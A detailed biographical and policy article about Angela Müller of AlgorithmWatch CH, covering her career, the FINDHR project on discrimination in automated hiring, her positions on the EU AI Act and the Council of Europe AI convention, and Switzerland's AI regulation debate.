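# Angela Müller: from human rights law to heading AlgorithmWatch CH

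## Her path from philosophy and law to AlgorithmWatch CH

Angela Müller is a Swiss human rights scholar and, as of late 2026, the executive director of AlgorithmWatch CH, a non-profit organisation in Zurich that investigates how algorithms and AI affect people and campaigns for rules on their use. She also sits on the executive board of AlgorithmWatch, the sister organisation in Berlin, and is one of its three shareholders. She does postdoctoral research at the University of Zurich and belongs to the Federal Media Commission (EMEK), which advises the Swiss government on media policy.

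AlgorithmWatch started around 2017, and AlgorithmWatch CH followed in 2020. Both concentrate on automated decision systems, which is software that makes decisions about people or prepares decisions for an official or manager to approve. Such software is used, for example, to rank job applicants or to estimate whether a convicted offender will reoffend.

Much of her work concerns two European legal texts from 2024. The EU AI Act is a regulation that sets duties according to how risky an AI system is. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the EU. Switzerland belongs to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, so it can join the convention, while the AI Act affects Switzerland only as foreign law, for instance when a Swiss firm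 sells a system on the EU market.

### Berne, Zurich and the early posts

Müller came to law through philosophy. She took a Master of Arts in Political and Economic Philosophy at the University of Berne, according to the biography in *States, Human Rights, and Distant Strangers* (2024), the book version of her doctoral thesis. The book is a better source for this than profiles elsewhere, which are less clear. For example, her AlgorithmWatch CH staff page, *Dr. Angela Müller*, mentions the master's degree and the Zurich doctorate in a single sentence, which can easily give the impression that she earned both in Zurich.

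For her early career, the biography lists posts at the University of Zurich, the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, the University of Berne, a foreign policy think tank and the Swiss foreign ministry. AlgorithmWatch's staff page *Angela Müller* adds an innovation platform. Neither source gives dates or job titles, and neither names the think tank or the platform. The Zurich post was probably at least partly her doctoral position, since she wrote her thesis within a research project there. The order of the other posts is unclear.

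Müller's doctoral thesis examined whether a state's human rights duties extend to people outside its territory. Matthias Mahlmann, professor of legal philosophy and international law at Zurich, led the project, and the Swiss National Science Foundation funded it. Müller also spent time as a visiting researcher abroad, at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem and at Columbia University in New York (dates not given), and in 2019 she convened a conference in Zurich on the same subject as her thesis. The law faculty approved the thesis on 10 March 2021 with the highest distinction.

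For some time afterwards she used the title "Dr. des.", which Swiss doctoral graduates use between the approval of a thesis and its publication. She still had it on her slides in May 2023. The title helps to date several undated profiles of her.

### From policy manager to the executive board

She changed fields before the faculty made its decision. According to AlgorithmWatch CH's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2022* (2023), she had been in charge of policy work there since early 2021, so she started the job within a few months of the end of her doctorate. An undated profile from this period, the University of Zurich's *Angela Müller*, gives her title as Senior Policy & Advocacy Manager. She had become Head of Policy & Advocacy by January 2022, judging by the title in AlgorithmWatch CH's entry for that month.

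The organisation's first director was Anna Mätzener, a mathematician who had edited scientific books and taught at a Zurich high school. According to AlgorithmWatch CH's *Dr. Anna Mätzener*, she held the post from September 2020 to October 2022. AlgorithmWatch CH's *A heartfelt thank you! Anna Mätzener is leaving us* (2022) announced on 30 August 2022 that Müller would take over in November and keep her policy job. The team grew from three people to five by the end of 2022, and three of the five had joined since September.

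The two organisations are legally separate. AlgorithmWatch CH is an association under Swiss law, with members and a volunteer board. The Berlin organisation is a non-profit limited company, whose shareholders have a say in the company but receive no profit. Müller became one of its three shareholders in February 2024, when the co-founder Lorenz Matzat left. AlgorithmWatch (2024) announced the change on 5 March. The other shareholders are Matthias Spielkamp, co-founder of both organisations, and Christina Elmer, a professor of data journalism in Dortmund. Returning to the subject of her thesis, Müller said at the time that the protection of human rights in dealing with AI "does not stop at national borders".

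It is less clear when she joined the Berlin executive board, but the evidence fits a date around the turn of 2024 to 2025. *Angela Mueller*, a 2024 speaker profile from Berlin Science Week, lists her as head of the policy team in both cities. AlgorithmWatch says she led that team for four years, which, counted from 2021, ends around the start of 2025. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, AlgorithmWatch CH referred to her and Spielkamp as "our Executive Directors".

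In Zurich, Müller reports to a board whose president is Spielkamp. The two also run the Berlin organisation together and own it with Elmer. When Müller became a shareholder, Spielkamp said this would bring the two offices closer together.

### How research turns into a demand

AlgorithmWatch CH calls its method "evidence-based advocacy". Researchers and journalists establish where a system is running and how it affects people. Policy staff turn the findings into demands on legislators, companies or public offices, and campaigners press those demands in public. Müller showed the same sequence on a slide in a May 2023 talk, *Algorithmen in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (algorithms in public administration). As director, she is responsible for the organisation's strategy, particularly its policy work and investigations.

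The organisation's policy work covers public administration, the formation of public opinion, the workplace, and sustainability. It uses the term "artificial intelligence" with some reluctance because, in its view, nobody has defined the term clearly, and companies and governments use it to suit their own purposes.

In November 2022, AlgorithmWatch CH started a project on algorithms at work with the trade union syndicom. Its staff first interviewed people and wrote an overview of what Swiss employers were doing. They then commissioned a legal opinion from the University of St. Gallen, which found gaps in the law on employees' say when a company brings in such systems. In November 2023, the two partners published demands meant to close some of those gaps. According to AlgorithmWatch CH's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024), politicians had worked these demands into parliamentary proposals by the end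 of that year.

AlgorithmWatch CH also conducts investigations. Between August and October 2023, ahead of the Swiss national elections, it worked with the research group AI Forensics and the Swiss broadcasters SRF and RTS to test Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, with questions about candidates and parties. The answers were so often outdated, incomplete, misleading or wrong that the investigators judged the chatbot unfit as a source for voters. Its footnotes made the problem worse by making the answers look reliable. The test covered one product in 2023 and doesn't establish the error rate of current chatbots, though the point about footnotes remains more relevant.

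The Atlas of Automation, a free online database of algorithmic systems in use in Switzerland, opened in June 2023 and had around 150 entries by the end of that year. To fill it, the organisation asked every cantonal administration which systems it used. The replies showed that the cantons themselves lacked an overview, which directly supports the demand that authorities be required to keep a public register.

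In its annual reports, AlgorithmWatch CH is fairly confident that its work changes things. In spring 2023, for example, it and another group, Digitale Gesellschaft, sent an open letter to the Swiss Federal Railways in the name of more than 17,000 people, objecting to a plan to monitor people in stations and sort them by age and sex. The railways dropped the plan, and AlgorithmWatch CH credits the protest. It may well be right, but the natural readers of an annual report are supporters and donors, and the sequence of events alone doesn't show how much the letter mattered compared with other pressures.

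AlgorithmWatch CH does all this with a small staff. Signer Consulting's *Bericht der Revisionsstelle zur eingeschränkten Revision* (2025), the auditor's report on the 2024 accounts, puts the average at no more than ten full-time posts, and the organisation's media page listed the posts of six people in May 2026. Together with earlier figures from AlgorithmWatch CH, the accounts cover the year of the handover and Müller's first two full years as director.

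| Year | Operating income (CHF) | Staff costs (CHF) | Surplus (CHF) | Net assets at year's end (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 384,266 | 309,730 | 4,644 | 5,224 |
| 2023 | 573,403 | 463,852 | 37,867 | 43,091 |
| 2024 | 744,186 | 559,151 | 45,190 | 88,281 |

Income nearly doubled in two years, and three quarters of the 2024 income went on staff. But net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered only six to seven weeks of that year's spending, and the balance sheet also shows 160,000 francs of short-term interest-bearing debt, up from none a year earlier.

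AlgorithmWatch CH is funded mainly by foundations and project grants. A fund of the Swiss retailer Migros paid for the start-up phase until the end of 2023. At the beginning of that year, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, a private foundation, began a three-year grant for the organisation's core work. The rest comes from project grants, private donations and fees. In the report on 2023, Müller and Spielkamp told supporters that securing and diversifying the funding would be a priority for 2024.

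In November 2023 AlgorithmWatch CH set up an unpaid advisory council of ten people from research, politics, business and civil society. The council has no decision-making power. Its members include the law professor Nadja Braun Binder and Min Li Marti, a member of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament.

### FINDHR: discrimination in automated hiring

FINDHR (Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation), the largest research project of Müller's time as director, began the month she took up the post. The EU's research programme Horizon Europe funded it, and the Swiss government supported the Swiss share. AlgorithmWatch CH worked on it with eleven partners, including universities in Barcelona, Amsterdam and Pisa, a Max Planck institute, the recruitment company Randstad and anti-discrimination organisations. The project was due to finish in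 October 2025, but the project page now gives January 2026 as the end date.

The project dealt with software that pre-sorts CVs or ranks applicants for a recruiter. Such software can repeat past discrimination in new decisions, often without the recruiter noticing. The project page, AlgorithmWatch CH's *How to Reduce Discrimination when Using Algorithms in Recruitment* (2022), describes the best-known case, a system Amazon reportedly developed that filtered out women's CVs during testing. Amazon said it dropped the system before putting it to use.

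Intersectional disadvantage arises from a combination of characteristics, such as sex together with age and origin, so checking one characteristic at a time can miss it. For example, a system might treat women and men equally on average, and older and younger applicants equally on average, but still rank older women lower.

Data protection law and anti-discrimination law also conflict here. To find out whether its software ranks women of a certain religion lower, an employer needs to know which applicants belong to that group, but European data protection law restricts the processing of such sensitive data. Anti-discrimination law gives employers a reason to process it, because they cannot correct a disadvantage without measuring it. The EU's project description, CORDIS's *Dealing with discrimination in algorithmic hiring*, included analysing this conflict among the project's tasks from the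 start.

Researchers also talked to people from underrepresented groups in seven countries: Albania, Bulgaria, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Serbia. Many described a series of automated rejections, often sent outside working hours, and concluded that no human had read their applications. Some had changed the spelling of their names to sound "more Western". Others had retouched their photographs or played down their experience so that a filter would not reject them as too old or overqualified. These accounts are good evidence of how applicants experience the systems and try to get past them, but they cannot show how often the software discriminates, because applicants never see how it ranked them.

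What came out of the three years is mostly practical:

- three toolkits, for software developers, for HR staff and for policymakers
- a guide to developing fairer recruitment software
- a framework for assessing and auditing a system's effects
- a protocol for monitoring outcomes once a system is in use, which combines legal and technical methods
- a Python package for checking rankings and reducing discriminatory patterns in them
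- a set of artificial CVs, modelled on real ones that about 1,100 people had donated
- training courses, and a manual for jobseekers

All of it is free to use. The project could publish a monitoring protocol but had no power to make companies adopt it, which is presumably why one of the three toolkits, *Just Hiring!*, addresses policymakers and regulators.

Müller's own role is documented only for the start of the project. For 2022, AlgorithmWatch CH lists her as one of three project managers, with Bettina Dürr and Jessica Wulf. Moira Daviet, a researcher who joined in November 2023, later took over as project manager and spoke for the project when AlgorithmWatch CH presented the results. The organisation's share of the work included case studies, the campaign for donated CVs and the toolkits. It seems fair to credit Müller with helping to set up the project and with running the organisation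 that did this work, but these documents don't link her to any particular finding or tool.

### Posts alongside the directorship

Müller has kept ties to academia. The University of Zurich's page *Dr. iur. Angela Müller* lists her as a postdoctoral researcher in its priority programme on equality of opportunity, and she belongs to the team of Mahlmann, her doctoral supervisor. The page gives no starting date.

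*Dr. des. Angela Mueller*, a speaker profile from the policy consultancy RegHorizon, lists her as vice-president of the UN Association Switzerland, an honorary post, but gives no dates. The profile is probably from 2022, because it describes her as following the Council of Europe committee that began negotiating the AI convention that year and does not yet mention the directorship she took up in November. Her current staff pages omit the vice-presidency, which suggests that it has ended.

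Müller was named to "100 Women in AI Ethics", an annual international list. The recognition is dated 2024, after the year in the list's title, but the organisers published the list at the end of 2023, when she had been director for just over a year. She was also nominated in 2023 for "The Pascal", a prize at the Swiss Digital Economy Awards.

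## Evidence and advocacy on European AI law

On 26 September 2022, a few weeks before she became director in Zurich, Müller gave evidence on the draft AI Act to the digital committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021. Member states' governments were negotiating compromise texts in the Council of the EU, and the European Parliament did not settle its position until June 2023. The Bundestag committee could press the German government, which had a vote in the Council, but could not amend EU law itself.

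Müller's *Sachverständigenstellungnahme* (2022), her written statement, answers questions from the committee. She spoke for AlgorithmWatch and said a broader coalition shared its positions. These positions came from the organisation's August 2021 submission to the Commission and a civil society statement with more than 120 signatories. The document is good evidence of what she argued, but it doesn't show which ideas were her own.

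### What she told the Bundestag

Most of her demands start from the question of who should have duties. The draft placed nearly all of them on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and few on the deployer, which uses it. The committee had asked whether the draft could prevent discrimination, for example against women and people of colour. Müller answered that better training data would help, but that unfair results can also come from a system's purpose and setting. For example, a provider can clean the data behind a program that scores benefit claimants, but it cannot know whether the office that buys the program will use the scores to offer help or to send inspectors. She therefore wanted deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before and during every new use, and to publish the results.

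In her view, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation did not fill this gap. It applies only to personal data, but a program that forecasts trends or assesses groups can affect people without processing any data about them. The regulation's article on automated decisions also doesn't cover a program whose recommendation an official approves.

Müller also objected to self-assessment. Providers must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. The draft required an outside check only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Providers of software for predictive policing, migration control or recruitment could assess their own products, although many are companies with a strong interest in selling them. She was also wary of the technical standards providers would use to assess themselves, because standards bodies are opaque,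 open to industry lobbying and short of expertise in fundamental rights. She asked for mandatory external audits or, failing that, for assessments that researchers and journalists could inspect.

The case for self-assessment rests largely on cost and capacity. According to a recital in the adopted Act, outside assessment should be limited, at least at first, because professional certifiers are experienced in product safety and AI poses different risks. This argument has held up fairly well. EU legislators still gave delays in national assessment frameworks as a reason for *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. But a shortage of certifiers doesn't justify keeping assessments secret, so the argument doesn't answer the second half of Müller's demand.

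The draft provided for a public EU database of high-risk systems on the market. Müller wanted it to show where each system is used, by which authority or company, and why. She argued that without this information, researchers cannot study the effects of AI systematically and politicians lack evidence for policy. She asked public authorities to register every AI system, whatever its risk, because people cannot choose a different authority to decide about them. The German government had already taken the same position on authorities.

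The draft gave no individual rights to people affected by a system, who often don't know that it has assessed them. Müller wanted them to have a right to be told about the assessment and a right to an explanation, even where a human took part in the decision. She also wanted them to be able to complain to a supervisory authority and request an investigation, either themselves or through an organisation.

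Müller raised two further objections to a compromise text of 15 July 2022 from the Czech government, which then chaired the Council. The text narrowed the definition of AI to systems that operate with "autonomy" and use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based techniques. She gave the example of SyRI, a Dutch government system for finding likely benefit fraud, which a court in The Hague stopped in 2020 for breaching the right to private life. By her account, SyRI consisted of a spreadsheet and a script that produced risk profiles, so it might fall outside the new definition even though it could harm people as much as a more complex system. She also argued that a narrow definition would reward companies for avoiding advanced techniques and so defeat the aim of promoting innovation.

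Industry argued for a narrower definition because the Commission's original one, which included statistical methods, could cover much ordinary software. That problem is real but smaller than it looks, because most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for. A spreadsheet that calculates stock levels, for example, would not have been subject to those duties under either definition.

The Czech text also limited the high-risk category to systems whose output takes effect immediately or forms the sole basis for a decision. Müller objected that this would exclude systems with some human oversight. One of her examples was the algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led to the government's resignation.

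Her strongest language was against a general exemption for national security, which the governments were discussing. Some months earlier, a text from the Slovenian presidency had excluded systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, according to ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law. Müller called such an exemption an extremely dangerous step and urged the German government to oppose it. She argued that "national security" is legally vague and that an authority could use it as a pretext for deploying a system that the Act would otherwise ban.

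She also thought the exemption was unnecessary. National security is the sole responsibility of member states, but the EU's Court of Justice had confirmed in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that EU rules can still apply in that context. A government could therefore set its own security policy while the company selling it the software met the same basic requirements as other suppliers on the EU market.

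The governments' reasons, given in Recital 24 of the adopted Act, are that military uses belong under international law and that national security is the member states' own responsibility, with its own operational needs and national rules. This is persuasive for weapons. On national security, it mostly restates a division of powers that Müller had already accepted, and it doesn't explain why a private supplier should be exempt too.

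Müller was asked whether the Act should also classify AI systems by the opportunities they offer, given that Germany and the EU stress AI's potential less than the US and China do. She rejected any weighing of safety, health and fundamental rights against economic interests. She wrote that innovation and protection had to go together because people need to trust AI systems before they will adopt them. She also opposed a new clause that would make a system's likely benefits one criterion for judging its risk level.

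Her answer is too strong as a general principle, since courts regularly weigh many fundamental rights against other interests. It works better against that clause, because a high-risk label imposes duties on a system but leaves it on the market, and a system that helps most people can still badly harm the few it misjudges.

### How the adopted Act compares

The EU's negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Digital Omnibus followed on 27 July 2026.

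| Demand in 2022 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Digital Omnibus of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on deployers | Partly met: rules on proper use, human oversight and monitoring (Art. 26) | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Rights impact assessment before use | Partly met: mainly for public bodies and public services (Art. 27) | Postponed to December 2027; may reuse parts of a data protection assessment |
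| Outside checks | Mostly not met: providers assess themselves, except for some biometric systems (Art. 43) | No change for uses such as hiring and policing |
| Public register of systems in use | Partly met: public bodies only, high-risk systems only (Art. 49) | Duty kept; less detail on systems that providers judge not high-risk |
| Information, explanation, complaint | Largely met, with weak remedies (Arts. 26, 85, 86) | The Commission's AI Office may act on complaints about some systems |
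| Broad definition of AI | Partly met: no list of techniques, but "autonomy" stays (Art. 3) | No change |
| No blanket security exemption | Not met (Art. 2(3)) | No change |

The limits on impact assessments affect hiring, the subject of FINDHR. A private company that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants has duties as a deployer, but it generally does not have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Article 27 requires this assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

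Private deployers don't have to register their use either. For public bodies, an exception in Article 49 removes much of what Müller wanted. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Her own examples of sensitive uses included predictive policing and migration control.

The change from the draft is larger on individual rights. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system's output contributed to a decision that significantly affects them, even if a human made the final decision. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) welcomes the right but doubts its practical effect. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices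 products on sale. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, which falls short of the investigation on request that Müller had asked for.

A different filter replaced the Czech wording on high-risk systems. Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a system in a listed area as not high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so the Dutch childcare algorithm probably would have too. The provider itself judges whether the exception applies, and must register any system it treats as not high-risk. The Omnibus removed the duty to summarise the grounds in that entry, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the judgment was sound.

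It is still unclear whether SyRI would count as AI. The definition now depends on whether a system "infers" its outputs from its input, and a recital excludes software that only executes rules written by humans. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the definition or the security exemption.

That exemption is close to the one Müller opposed. It covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body is involved, so private suppliers also benefit. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, supports her legal argument by concluding that the exemption contravenes earlier EU case law. It also suggests that the damage may be limited, because a future judgment could make the Act consistent with that case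 law, and because national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act covers. The word "exclusively" further limits the exemption, since a system that the police also use against ordinary crime stays within the Act.

Müller also lost the argument over a clause in Article 7 that requires the Commission to consider a system's likely benefits when it decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list.

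The delay matters more than any change of wording for the demands that she won at least in part. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the duties of deployers now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing. The articles on registration and explanation are not postponed, but they depend on that classification, so they will probably have little effect before then. For high-risk systems that public authorities already have by that date, the deadline is 2 August 2030. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected, and said they were not lowering the level of protection. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

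The table does not show that Müller caused any of the matches. More than 120 organisations had signed the coalition's statement, the German government shared part of the demand for registration, and the Dutch scandals were themselves a strong argument.

### Her verdict on a product safety law

After the deal on the Act, apparently in early 2024, Müller told Democracy Technologies in an interview that the name "AI Act" was somewhat misleading. She described the Act as a product safety law designed to harmonise the EU's digital market, under which AI systems receive the same CE marking as child car seats and hair dryers. Product safety law normally protects health and safety, but here it must also protect fundamental rights. She doubted that such a technical approach could do that because, as she had told the Bundestag, the harm depends heavily on the context of use. For the same reason, she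 saw limits to risk categories, which assume that someone can tell in advance how risky a system is.

The description of the Act as a product safety law fits its core well, since its first article gives the functioning of the internal market as its first purpose. It fits the impact assessments and the right to an explanation less well, because these concern what a deployer does to a person. Campaigners had demanded both provisions, which make the Act less purely a product safety law than the draft was and move it partly in the direction Müller wanted.

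Müller said civil society had been heavily involved because few people had expertise in both AI and human rights. She counted among its wins the impact assessments for public authorities, the registration of systems in use and sustainability transparency for very large AI models. The last of these partly met her 2022 call for developers and users of AI to document their systems' resource consumption. Her main complaint was that the member states had weakened several of the bans with exceptions. AlgorithmWatch titled its press release on the deal "Key safeguards and dangerous loopholes".

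### Two roles at the Council of Europe

Müller was an expert in one Council of Europe process and a campaigner in another. The expert group, CDCJ-ADMIN-AI, belonged to the Committee on Legal Cooperation and dealt with AI in administrative law, for example when an authority uses software to detect benefit fraud or assign refugees to regions. It first met on 3 November 2022 and was due to finish by December 2023. Its members were representatives of member states, experts from independent organisations and consultants.

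The group was to propose what the committee should do next on AI and administrative law, and to update *The Administration and You*, a Council of Europe handbook for public authorities, to cover algorithmic systems. Its work was guidance and did not have the force of a treaty. Müller took part as an expert but was hardly neutral, since AlgorithmWatch CH announced that its participation would help make people's interests and basic rights the benchmark for automation in public administration.

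States negotiated the AI convention separately, and Müller worked on it from outside the talks. In *Battle in Strasbourg*, she introduced a joint statement by AlgorithmWatch and ten other organisations, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, Access Now and Fair Trials. The statement probably dates from the summer of 2023, since the talks had then been running for just over a year. The signatories feared that the negotiators were weakening the convention, and called on states to put people before commercial interests and to write explicit safeguards into the text.

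In the Democracy Technologies interview, Müller explained two loopholes that an open letter to the negotiators had singled out. The first was an option in the draft that would have applied the convention only to public authorities, unless a state chose to extend it. She said that the first international AI treaty would then let companies, including Big Tech, "go on doing whatever they want", and she wanted it to cover both public and private bodies. The second was a general exemption for national security. She argued that states interpret that term very differently and tend to invoke it in policing and migration, where the people affected are more likely to suffer human rights violations. Her examples were border control, predictions of terrorism risk and the surveillance of public space.

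The campaigners got part of what they wanted on companies and little on security. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. For other private actors, states must address the risks, either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reported that the Assembly approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024 but, like Müller, regretted the imbalance between the public and private sectors.

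Norway, Ukraine and the EU have already made different choices about private actors. According to the Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Overheid.nl, Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine opted for other measures. The EU will apply them through the AI Act. Where companies in the EU are concerned, the convention's protection therefore depends heavily on the Act, including its gaps and postponed dates.

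By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Switzerland signed on 27 March 2025 but has not ratified it. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing.

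Even in force, the AI convention would not let individuals bring claims under it to the European Court of Human Rights. But Müller pointed out that a person can bring a case there by claiming that an AI system violated their rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights, and that the court can take the AI convention into account when it interprets those rights.

### The Paris summit

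In February 2025, Müller and Matthias Spielkamp represented AlgorithmWatch at the AI Action Summit, which the French government hosted in Paris. Headlines focused mainly on money, as France announced €109 billion of planned investment in AI and the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had signed the AI convention five months earlier, declined to sign the summit's non-binding declaration.

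Müller and Spielkamp published their observations the following week in "AI Action Summit in Paris – a missed opportunity?". AlgorithmWatch's introduction to the article criticized the "billion-dollar promises" and "the Big Tech party beats that never stop pounding".

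## Her part in Switzerland's debate on AI rules

Müller advises the Swiss state as well as campaigning for it to act. She sits on EMEK and, according to her AlgorithmWatch CH staff page, belongs to expert groups within the federal administration and has testified as an expert witness before the Swiss parliament. The page gives no dates and doesn't name the expert groups, the parliamentary committee or the subject of her evidence. It also doesn't include when she joined EMEK or whether she worked on any EMEK report about AI. The roles show that she has access to federal policymaking, but not how much she has influenced it.

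### What she asked for in 2024

In November 2023 the Federal Council ordered an overview of possible approaches to regulating AI, due by the end of 2024. Shortly before that deadline, Müller and Estelle Pannatier, a policy and advocacy manager on her staff, set out their demands in AlgorithmWatch CH's *Welche KI wollen wir?* (2024) ("Which AI do we want?").

Despite her work on the AI Act, Müller favoured targeted changes in different areas of Swiss law, alongside general rules such as those on data protection and discrimination. She and Pannatier wrote that a single "AI law" would hardly be the right way to protect fundamental rights, democracy and sustainability. They thought lawmakers should first check how far existing laws already reach.

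They also wanted rules to depend on a system's effects, whether or not it meets a technical definition of AI. Müller had pointed out in Berlin that a narrow definition might not have covered SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system. As a first step, they wanted Switzerland to sign and ratify the AI convention and then implement it ambitiously. On product safety and liability, they asked only that the government examine how to keep Swiss law compatible with EU law.

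Discrimination was a priority for AlgorithmWatch CH, which in September 2024 had submitted an appeal on the subject to the Federal Council, backed by 45 organisations, more than 70 people from research and business, and members of parliament from six parties. Fundamental rights bind Swiss authorities directly, but private companies have weaker duties, so Müller and Pannatier wanted to extend protection against discrimination to companies. They also wanted to lower the burden of proof and allow collective legal action. These changes matter in hiring, for example, because rejected applicants cannot see how a program ranked everyone else and so have little chance of proving discrimination on their own.

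For public authorities, they largely repeated what Müller had asked of the EU: compulsory impact assessments, a public register of systems, and rights for affected people to be told, to receive reasons and to challenge the decision. They also wanted authorities to set conditions on a system from the moment they buy or develop it.

They described bans as a last resort but still wanted several. They would prohibit biometric recognition in publicly accessible places, whether live or from recordings. This is stricter than the AI Act, which allows the police some exceptions even for live recognition. Their list also included most emotion recognition, biometric sorting by sensitive characteristics, and some forms of predictive policing and social scoring. The bans would also cover sales and exports, so a Swiss company could not sell a system abroad that was illegal at home. This fits Müller's concern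 in her thesis with people outside a state's territory.

Other demands concerned large technology companies. Online platforms would have to explain how they recommend and remove content, and give researchers access to data. Providers of large generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video, would have to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and democracy. If harm occurred, they would have to show that they had done enough to prevent it, whereas normally the injured party has to prove fault. Müller and Pannatier also wanted providers to measure and publish their environmental impact, and technology companies to take responsibility for working conditions in their supply chains, including for the people who label training data.

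The paper sets out a clear direction but doesn't estimate what the measures would cost companies or authorities, and it gives little indication of which demands should come first after the convention. This made it fairly easy for a government looking for a limited package to accept the general approach and leave out the expensive parts.

### A treaty and a late draft

On 12 February 2025, the day after the Paris summit ended, the government announced that Switzerland would ratify the AI convention, amend its law where necessary and continue regulating AI in specific sectors such as healthcare and transport, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025). Rules across all sectors would be limited to central areas affecting fundamental rights. The law firm Bär & Karrer summed up the decision in the title of its client note, *No Swiss AI Act* (2025).

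Müller got much of the form she had asked for in the November paper, including the convention and a sector-by-sector approach, but the content was less certain. Bär & Karrer point out that the convention doesn't bind private parties directly or give individuals claims against them. Companies will therefore have new duties only where Swiss lawmakers create them. The government could satisfy the treaty with far weaker rules for companies than Müller wanted.

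The government had legal reasons for choosing the convention over the AI Act. According to the legal analysis prepared for the overview and published by the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM), Swiss law already applies fully to AI. Ratifying the convention would require adjustments, while moving closer to the AI Act would require extensive legislation.

Parliamentary questions to the government soon raised several points that Müller and Pannatier had also made. The questions, reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, included whether the government saw no need to ban uses such as social scoring, why it generally refrained from regulating product safety and liability, why sustainability played no role, and why Switzerland should wait until the end of 2026 for a proposal. The overlap shows that these concerns had support in parliament, but not that AlgorithmWatch CH prompted the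 questions.

A draft bill was originally due to go out to consultation by the end of 2026, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, a text from Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH). The Federal Office of Justice is writing the bill. It invited participants to a working day on 27 October 2025 to discuss how to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention, and prepared *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025) as background material.

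The draft will miss its deadline by a few months. The Federal Council took note of an interim report on 28 October 2026, and Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) gives spring 2027 as the new date for the consultation. In a Swiss consultation, cantons, parties and associations comment on a draft before the government sends a bill to parliament. As of December 2026 the consultation has not begun, so binding rules are probably at least two years away.

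The general rules will cover areas such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination. The non-discrimination rules could meet one of Müller's main demands if the draft gives private employers, banks and insurers new duties. The government also plans non-binding measures, including guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments. The Federal Office of Communications has already published a guide for associations and companies writing their own AI codes.

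It also surveyed all federal offices about current and planned measures in their sectors. According to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), the survey is meant to show where authorities work with AI and where the risks lie. This is useful, but much less than the register Müller wants. A survey of federal offices goes out of date and leaves out systems in the cantons, which run most policing and schools. People also can't learn from it whether a program played a part in a decision about them.

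### The case for light rules

The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the February 2025 decision. It argued that existing Swiss law already applies to AI, that many laws are "KI-ready" (ready for AI), and that lawmakers should make only selective improvements. It wanted them to regulate the process rather than the tool, by responding to specific problems in specific sectors instead of restricting the technology to prevent every problem in advance.

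A good argument for this is that rules written for a particular technology soon become outdated, while general ones can survive several generations of it. For example, a law against unfair dismissal can apply whether a manager or a program chose whom to dismiss. economiesuisse quoted the government's overview, which called Switzerland's technology-neutral law a stable foundation as AI continues to develop.

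Politicians have made a similar case. Albert Rösti, the federal minister who signed the AI convention for Switzerland, said in July 2026 that international governance of AI was a good thing if "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). A month earlier, the canton of Zurich's economy minister, Carmen Walker Späh, discussed the canton's ambition to become a global AI hub in Netzwoche's *Warum Zürich für eine möglichst schlanke KI-Regulierung kämpft* (2026) ("Why Zurich is fighting for the leanest possible AI regulation").

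Voluntary measures are central to this approach. In February 2026, Rösti chaired a meeting where participants discussed industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards as ways to implement the convention. The Swiss Federal Administration's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) mentions ideas on self-regulation from the media and energy industries. In a separate debate about protecting minors online, the digital industry association Swico (2026) similarly wants any new measures coordinated with existing self-regulation.

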